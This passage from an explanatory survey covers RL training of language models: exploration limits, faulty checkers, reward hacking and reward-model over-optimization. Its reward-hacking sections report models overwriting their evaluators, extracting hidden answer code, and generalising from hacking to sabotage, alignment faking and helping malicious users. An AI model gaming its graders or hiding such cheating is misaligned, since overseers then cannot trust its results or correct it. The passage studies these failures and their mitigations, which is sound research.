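Their own training run shows how slow the improvement can be. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning. Once a model always answers a question correctly, the score no longer reflects whether its reasoning was good.

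### Controlling what the model has already learned

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text Qwen learned from. If a trained Qwen model solves an unfamiliar kind of problem, the method may already have been in that text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on problems they generated themselves.

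Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations presented as a story about, for example, the animals in a zoo, and adding operations made it harder. The researchers first trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text to imitate solutions to problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with GRPO on four different ranges of difficulty. In their tests, an attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky answers can't explain the results.

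On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on scored attempts raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The starting model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to rise.

Pass@128 did rise when the researchers trained the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could occasionally solve. It rose on new problems of that length and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model's accuracy had been close to zero. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less useful because the model almost never solved them, and training on problems with 7 to 10 operations mostly repeated what it already knew.

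A further experiment varied the story setting of the problems instead of their length. The starting model had trained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. It then trained on scored attempts split equally between the two settings. It learned to solve longer problems in the second setting, even those with 20 operations, when that setting had made up 1% of the original training text, but not when it had made up 0.1% or less.

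Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies. They say Yue and colleagues found little expansion because language models have already seen a lot of standard mathematics and programming. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues can't verify it for models whose training text is secret. The longest problems in their own experiment used only operations that the model had already learned. Combining familiar steps into much longer chains did extend what the model could do, but it is a modest kind of discovery.

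### Learning a task from zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that a starting model could not do at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored marks, and the factory has to accept or reject the robot according to a rule. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen solutions during its earlier training.

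In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none. Given these 12,800 failures, its average success rate could still be as high as about one in 4,300, but not much higher.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress on the 742 training puzzles, because every attempt in a group failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. For example, a factory that rejects every tape earns credit for the tests where rejection is correct. Scores rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, but the model produced almost no complete solutions.

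The successful approach started with partial credit and then gave points only for complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the training puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it ended up solving nearly all of the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of little apparent progress.

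The number of attempts makes the jump less surprising. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, for a total of about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps. Even if only one in 10,000 succeeded, the model would have had about 35 complete solutions to learn from.

The model also reached near-complete success without partial credit when it was trained on basic puzzles and then on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles. A different family of about the same difficulty, which required the model to read the tape as a number, didn't help. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's partial scores rose a little with partial credit, but it never found a complete solution.

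### Why partial credit failed elsewhere

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the center to the end of a particular branch. The model never succeeded. All four training methods they tried failed, including two that score individual steps and one that encourages varied attempts.

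The results probably differ because the partial credit came from different sources. Sun and colleagues ran each program on many test cases, and an incorrect program can pass some of them, so attempts that all failed could still receive different scores. Prakash and Buvanesh used step scores, which measure whether a step makes eventual success more likely. One method, VinePPO, estimates this by having the model continue several times from before the step and several times from after it, then comparing the success rates. If no continuation succeeds, both rates are 0 and so is their difference. The step scores were therefore as uninformative as the outcome score.

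A score that varies can still be useless, so that explanation is incomplete. Prakash and Buvanesh also had a stronger model write the continuations. It succeeded often enough that step scores were nonzero about half the time, but the model in training still failed and often began to repeat words or characters. They think the stronger model worked too differently from the model in training. Partial credit seems to help only if earning more of it brings the model in training closer to a full solution.

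Easier problems did help. When half the training graphs had five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large graphs without any change to the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches didn't work, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Graphs with very short branches didn't work either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. Mixing all the sizes worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which easy problems will help.

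They also found that training can carry over to larger graphs. A copy of the model that practiced only on the five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. It had learned to solve problems that the starting model could not, although it had never earned a point on any of them while practicing.

The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both show that ordinary training fails when every attempt fails, and that suitable easier problems can overcome this. In both, a model learned a task it had shown no success at, without seeing a demonstration. But people designed the easier problems and the partial scores, and finding those may be much of what makes an unsolved problem hard. Sun and colleagues add that a large, mixed training set may give a model too few chances at any one hard problem, so an average over many problems could miss abilities that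 more focused training would produce.

Their other experiments suggest limits to what transfers. They trained the same Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The trained model could combine skills it had practiced separately, solving 60% to 70% of some combinations that it had almost never solved before. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as recognizing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat exactly.

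### Searching for information

A model that can use tools has another way to reach new answers. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to search for the film, find the director's name, and then search for that person. If it can search only once, extra attempts won't help much, because it needs the result of the first search to know what to search for next.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to such tasks by limiting the number of searches as well as attempts. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions and another to imitate 200 worked examples for the same questions. They gave each model 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt.

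| Test problems (100 of each) | Starting model | Imitation | Scored attempts | Gained by scored attempts | Lost by scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on scored attempts expanded what the model could do, especially when one search depended on another, but the evidence is weak. Among problems with dependent searches, the trained model gained five problems and lost one. If training made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search problem gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence if one decides to combine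 them after seeing the results.

On the mathematics problems, training on searches left the number solved at 84, but the model solved three new ones and no longer solved three others. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so some problems are bound to move in or out of the solved group by luck.

The comparison with imitation is somewhat stronger. On problems where one search depended on another, the model trained on scored attempts solved nine that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the other solved. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But this shows only that scored attempts worked better than one particular set of worked examples, not that they added abilities the starting model lacked. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly made the model rely more on strategies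 it already had and use the retrieved information better.

### Adding help from a stronger model

The curriculum that Cai and colleagues tested on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models produced the largest overall gain in pass@256. It raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models on the AIME and MATH500, whereas ordinary training on scored attempts lowered it by 0.5 points.

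Their method also included worked solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after many tries and ten that it hadn't solved in 256 attempts. The model first learned to imitate the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and then practiced on a larger set with an answer key. The 9.8 points therefore aren't evidence of what scored attempts do alone, particularly since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k.

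Still, the teacher supplied only 20 solutions per round, or 60 in total, far fewer than distillation normally uses. The teacher may have supplied the missing methods while the scored attempts made them reliable, as Cai and colleagues describe it. A developer with access to a stronger model may therefore need only a few of its solutions to extend a weaker one. This offers no obvious help to a developer training the strongest model, unless people can write the solutions.

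### What theory says about rare solutions

Several recent papers try to prove how much the result of training depends on the starting model's chance of success. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats training as able to learn from a correct response only if that response's probability is above some threshold. If no correct response to a problem is above the threshold, training gets no useful signal from that problem, and the model can score 0 when the best possible score is 1.

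This follows almost directly from the definition, which is stricter than real training because Chen and colleagues apply the threshold to each response separately. Suppose there are 10,000 correct ways to write a solution, each with a probability of one in 100,000. None would pass a threshold of one in 1,000, but their combined probability is 10%, so about one in ten attempts during training would be correct.

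They also analyze letting an outside model correct a few words during an attempt before the original model continues. If the original model would have given every correct next token a probability of at least ν, then N corrections can reveal solutions up to (1/ν)^N times less likely than those it would normally find. With ν at 1% and two corrections, the factor is 10,000, though this is an upper limit that the corrections may not reach. The theory also assumes that some solutions can be too improbable for the model to learn from even when it is shown them, so more corrections are not always better.

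Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the starting model by its total probability of giving a best response, which avoids the trouble with counting responses separately. Their measure, called coverage, is

C = average over problems of 1 / (probability of a best response)

For one problem, C is the average number of attempts a model needs to find a best response, so a 1% chance per attempt gives a C of 100. Smaller values are better. For a set of problems, C is the average across them, so a few hard problems can dominate it. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 99 problems and a one-in-a-million chance on another, C is about 10,000. If its chance on even one problem is zero, C is infinite.

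Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage does not guarantee fast learning with the basic policy gradient. They construct a single problem for which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. During training, the average score rises steadily, but the probability of the best response falls until it is extremely small. The model then needs an enormous number of further steps to recover. They call this coverage collapse.

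It happens because the policy gradient favors responses that are already common. Suppose a response that scores 1 has a probability of 5%, a response that scores 0.9 has a probability of 80%, and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.77, so both good responses are better than average. But each one's push is its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.05 × 0.23 = 0.012 for the best response and 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.104 for the second best. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the second-best response grows partly by taking probability from the best one. With a learning rate of 0.2, one update raises the average score to 0.775 and lowers the probability of the best response to about 4.95%.

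The proof assumes that the probability of each response can change independently and that the gradient is exact, so neither interference between problems nor unlucky sampling causes the collapse. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to let the model reach a nearly perfect score is also too weak to protect the best response.

The result is a worst case, and it doesn't directly explain why pass@256 fell in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Their answer key scored each response 0 or 1, so the average score on a single problem is the probability of a correct response, and one can't rise while the other falls. The losses more likely came from unlucky sampling or from training on one problem changing the answers to another, both of which Huang and colleagues excluded. Coverage collapse is a greater danger with partial credit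 or a learned grader, where a common, fairly good answer can displace a rare, better one.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a remedy works for a simplified model that adjusts only how it uses a fixed set of learned features. The remedy combines a strong KL penalty with regular resets of the reference model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, so that many small, safe improvements can add up to a large one. For this simplified model, the number of attempts and training steps needed depends on the starting model's coverage.

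A guarantee of this kind doesn't apply to a starting model that never succeeds, because C is then infinite, but that doesn't prove such a model can't learn. The model that practiced on five-by-five graphs would have had an extremely large C for the ten-by-ten graphs before training, yet it learned to solve most of them. The theory would have to describe how learning on one problem changes the chances of success on another, which a measure based only on the starting model leaves out.

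## What happens when an automated checker makes mistakes?

An automated checker can be wrong in two ways. A false rejection gives no point to a correct attempt, such as an answer of 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. A false acceptance gives a point to a wrong attempt, such as a program that fails only on an input nobody tested.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes by automated checkers. Programs that compare answers with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The share accepted also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers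 written in different forms.

Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection, so the longer tests wrongly rejected some too. A model can also earn undeserved points by guessing, and *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) relates this to the number of options. With four options, a model that reasons badly and then guesses at random is right a quarter of the time.

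### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose a checker accepts each correct attempt with probability t and each wrong attempt with probability f, and nothing else about the attempt affects its verdict. An attempt's average score is then

average score = f + (t − f) × c

where c is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect checker would give a score of c. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the policy gradient, so f drops out, and what remains is the perfect checker's gradient multiplied by t − f. If the checker accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, the average update points in the right direction but is only 70% as large. If t equals f, the scores carry no information. If t is smaller than f, training makes wrong attempts more probable.

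Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems, varying the checker's error rates. Accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory also predicts that, as long as t − f is positive, the checker's mistakes slow training but don't change the final accuracy.

That prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp((t − f) / β) instead of exp(1 / β). In the earlier example, where β was 0.2, a perfect checker raised the success rate from 1% to about 60%. A checker with t − f = 0.7 would raise it to only 25%, however long training lasts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise proves that faulty scores lead to a worse final policy. In its experiments, which used a KL penalty and a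 fixed amount of training, random mistakes lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

### Why hard problems are fragile

Suppose a checker accepts all correct attempts (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), so t − f is 0.95. On a hard problem where 2% of attempts are correct, it accepts 20 correct attempts out of 1,000 and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 29% of the rewarded attempts are correct. On an easier problem where half the attempts are correct, the same checker accepts 500 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the rewarded attempts are correct.

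About 72% of groups of 16 attempts at the hard problem contain no correct attempt. With a perfect checker, GRPO would learn nothing from them. The faulty checker accepts at least one wrong attempt in more than half of these groups, and the update then makes that attempt more probable. As a result, in about 41% of all groups the only rewarded attempts are wrong, while only 28% of groups contain a correct attempt. The average update still favors correct attempts, because the checker accepts them every time and accepts any given mistake only one time in 20. But it takes many more groups for the updates to average out in that direction.

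The extra points also increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a large group, this shrinks the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts by about half, from 7.1 to 3.7, even though t − f has barely changed.

False rejections do much less harm here. If the checker instead rejected 5% of correct attempts and accepted no wrong ones, 19 of the 20 correct attempts would still get their point. Gupta and Joshi report a result consistent with this from experiments by Rad and colleagues. With t − f at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when the scores were correct.

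### Training with deliberately faulty checkers

Researchers can measure the damage from a checker's mistakes by changing some of a reliable checker's scores. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this with MBPP's tests in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, as did Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, with mathematics problems.

| Experiment | Deliberate mistakes | Correct scores | Faulty scores |
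|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | All scores reversed for 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | All scores reversed in 30% of groups | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Scores reversed for 10% of individual attempts | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of individual test results reversed | 88.4 | 85.2 |

(The first row gives the percentage of problems solved, and the others the average percentage of tests passed. The baseline of 89.0 averages two late evaluations, while 88.4 comes from the last one.)

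Reversing 10% of individual scores hurt performance at least as much as reversing every score in 30% of groups, probably because reversing a whole group doesn't create differences between attempts that had the same score. If every attempt in a group failed, reversing all the scores marks them all as passing, so their advantages are still zero. Reversing only one score marks that attempt as better than the others when it wasn't.

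These losses are small but uncertain. With 20% of groups reversed, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of less than one point, with a margin of error that allows for almost three. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Tolerance also varies between models. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed scores, although t − f was still 0.4.

Wrong answer keys are a different problem, because a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers with wrong ones that the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model had itself produced. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The model already tended to give these answers, so it earned points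 easily and training did little to encourage other reasoning. After training on wrong answers alone, it was still more accurate than the starting model on a single attempt, but up to 6.1% less accurate when both models got several attempts.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a collection of database questions and found errors in 372 of the reference answers. Five models trained on the original answers were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

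### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems, and the checker accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the model's attempts. The false acceptance rate is only about 1%, so the checker looks accurate. But attempts with the phrase always score 1 and the others average 0.2, so training makes the phrase more common. As it spreads, the false acceptance rate climbs towards 100%, and the gap between the true and false acceptance rates, t − f, falls to zero. Random mistakes can't grow like this, because they are equally likely for every kind of attempt.

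In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's systematic mistakes affect training on long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a small Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused errors in the program that detected the language.

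False acceptances did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi found that when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Each word came with a different kind of solution. "Certainly" came at the start of mostly sound working, while "python" came with code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result. In further tests with many three-token phrases, among those that went with bad solutions, common phrases led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear during training.

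The initial error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage a checker's mistakes do. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one, the range of wrong answers that earned a point was halved, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

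Some systematic mistakes do little harm because the model never learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang (2026) that kept the false acceptances in MBPP's original tests. These false acceptances inflated the training score by 8.37 points but changed results on other problems by only 0.2 points, and they didn't become more common over 800 training steps. Human raters can also be misled, and learned graders can make exploitable mistakes that are harder to list in advance.

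### Gains from random scores

When Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random scores, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, even though a correct attempt was no more likely to earn a point than a wrong one. Correct scores raised it by 29.1. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

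Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training with wrong answer keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed the right answers, training on the rest worked about as well as giving a point for any answer in the required box. At least part of the original gain may therefore have come from learning the format.

Researchers still disagree about why training on random scores can improve a model. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random increases and decreases in that probability cancel on average. Clipping removes some of these changes but not others, which can favor what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, which works well on these problems. But *Exploration vs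 Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random scores mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Memorization is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. On new problems, only correct scores gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random or wrong scores lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

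The prompt may also contribute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random scores on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

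Memorization probably explains much of the Qwen result, but it explains the gains in other models less well. Either way, a higher test score doesn't prove that the model learned anything useful from the grader's scores. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating such experiments with random scores, with more than one family of models, and with test problems newer than the model.

### Reward hacking in programming

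Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A coding model might handle only the cases in the tests, find the expected answers, or alter the program that grades it. Most of the measurements below come from studies that Gupta and Joshi review.

Rajan (2026) measured how often tests allow hacking. An automated attacker looked for a fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Thaman (2026) measured how often models exploit such weaknesses, and found rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models using software tools.

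Training on faulty scores can make hacking much more common. Wu and Tang (2026) trained models that could overwrite their own evaluator. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of problems. Its early hacks failed and it went back to honest attempts, but later it tried hacking again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest attempts rarely earned a point, so training on hard problems is also fragile in this way.

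A model can also pick up hacking by imitation. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six started hacking within the first 100 steps of training on scored attempts, and their true performance collapsed. This training made a rare habit from the demonstrations common, much as it can make a rare correct method reliable.

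*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), from Claude developer Anthropic, examines how learning to hack a grader affects a model's other behavior. The researchers gave a model information about ways to hack graders, then trained it on real programming tasks with exploitable ones. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage code. Standard safety training fixed its behavior in ordinary conversations but not in tasks where it acted on its own. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the other bad behavior. This suggests that the other behavior developed because the model associated hacking with wrongdoing. Because the researchers supplied the information about hacking, the study doesn't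 show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

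| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but considers none of these estimates robust. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its cheating.

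### What reduces the damage

If mistakes are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each score s with

(s − f) / (t − f)

If the checker accepts 80% of correct attempts (t = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), the corrected score is 1.29 for an accepted attempt and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct attempts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. GRPO must use these scores without its usual normalization, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo the correction.

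Their second method needs only the false rejection rate, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. They tested both methods with a checker whose false rejections depended on the answer's format. Without correction, training lowered a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the second method raised the score to 31.9%, and with the first to 31.2%. With an ordinary answer checker, rechecking and correction together added only 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models. Using the small language model as the only grader was worse than using the ordinary checker.

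Such corrections don't make up for a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang tested five improved versions of GRPO, including the second of these methods, using a key with half its answers wrong. The best version only matched ordinary GRPO and produced a model more than 3% less accurate than one trained on correct answers, so someone has to fix the key itself.

When a model has found a mistake in the checker that it can exploit, occasionally using a correct checker may be enough to limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker in one training step out of ten, and models that had stopped improving began to improve again. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever the faulty checker rewarded, but they learned to combine it with correct working.

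Making tests harder to exploit can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that Thaman's changes to the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks that models completed. Rajan repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for a total of $3.60. But 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the known correct solution, so developers need to run new tests against that solution before using them.

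Wu and Tang instead identified a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied hacking, and reduced the credit that attempts showing this pattern received during training. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Nobody knows how well the method works against other kinds of hacking. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defense during training against false acceptances that a model could exploit, and each study covered a single task or a few models.

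## Does a learned grader stay reliable while a model trains against it?

Developers can't write a program to check whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is useful, so they often use a reward model, a grader trained on people's judgments. Its mistakes depend on the patterns it learned from those judgments. The model it grades also keeps changing during training, so the reward model is soon scoring responses unlike any that people judged.

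### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained graders on comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. A person sees two attempts and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

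Here r(A) and r(B) are the grader's scores for the two attempts. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Elo ratings in chess convert a rating difference into a chance of winning in much the same way.

Training adjusts the grader to make the choices people made more probable, by reducing −log P(the choice made) for each comparison. If the grader gave A a 73% chance of being chosen and the person chose A, this loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, so surprising choices change the grader more.

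Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. The formula also implies that people almost never pick the worse attempt when the gap in scores is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

### Rating what people cannot easily demonstrate

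Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it isn't obvious how to write a program that scores one. The researchers instead compared 900 pairs of one- or two-second clips. In less than an hour, the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) describes training the same robot to do a double backflip with 300 comparisons. Training succeeded with a grader that used the whole sequence, but failed with one that scored each moment separately, because that grader couldn't count the rotations.

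Training on people's choices can work better than training on an exact score. In the racing game Enduro, a program trained on the game's own score learned slowly because it rarely passed another car by chance. People comparing clips tended to favor any progress towards passing a car, so a program trained on their choices had more to learn from and ended up with a higher game score.

The backflip experiment didn't include a model trained on demonstrations, so it doesn't show that rating works better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods more directly. It used Reddit posts that came with short summaries written by the posters themselves. One set of models learned to imitate those summaries. The researchers then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, trained a grader on them, and trained further models against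 the grader.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the authors' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained against the grader reached about 70%, although part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries. Adjusted for length, its rate was about 65%.

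The model therefore outdid the average demonstrator, but the demonstrators were Reddit users, not professional editors. The human comparisons used to train the model took thousands of hours to collect, and Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect a similar amount of high-quality demonstrations, which might have narrowed the gap.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could train a model against its grader. They trained several models against an early version of the grader, each with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, people at first rated the summaries better, then worse, while the grader's scores predicted further improvement. Eventually, the grader's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Training against an imperfect grader past the point where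 true quality stops rising is called over-optimization.

Fixed programs have the same problem. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models. On summaries from models trained against the learned grader, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The learned grader lost reliability more slowly than ROUGE and still matched people's choices 62% of the time on those summaries. But when people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the grader scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

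Measuring this decline precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a large learned grader, which they called the gold grader, and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. It had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against a small grader and scored the model's responses with the gold grader.

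They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a question and the small grader picks its favorite, so the model itself never changes. The choice still changes which responses come out, and the KL divergence from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The other method was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the true score well:

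best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's score is 0, and a and b are constants that depend on the grader and the method. The first term is how much the score would rise if optimization kept improving it at a steady rate, and the second is the growing loss from the grader's mistakes.

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the true score for best-of-n is d − 0.25d², which is highest when 1 − 0.5d = 0, or d = 2.

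| d | KL divergence | Responses to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

Picking the response that the small grader scores highest out of 22,000 gives no better result than picking the highest-scoring of six. With 24 million responses, the highest-scoring one is on average no better than a response chosen at random, even though the grader's top score keeps rising as the number of responses grows.

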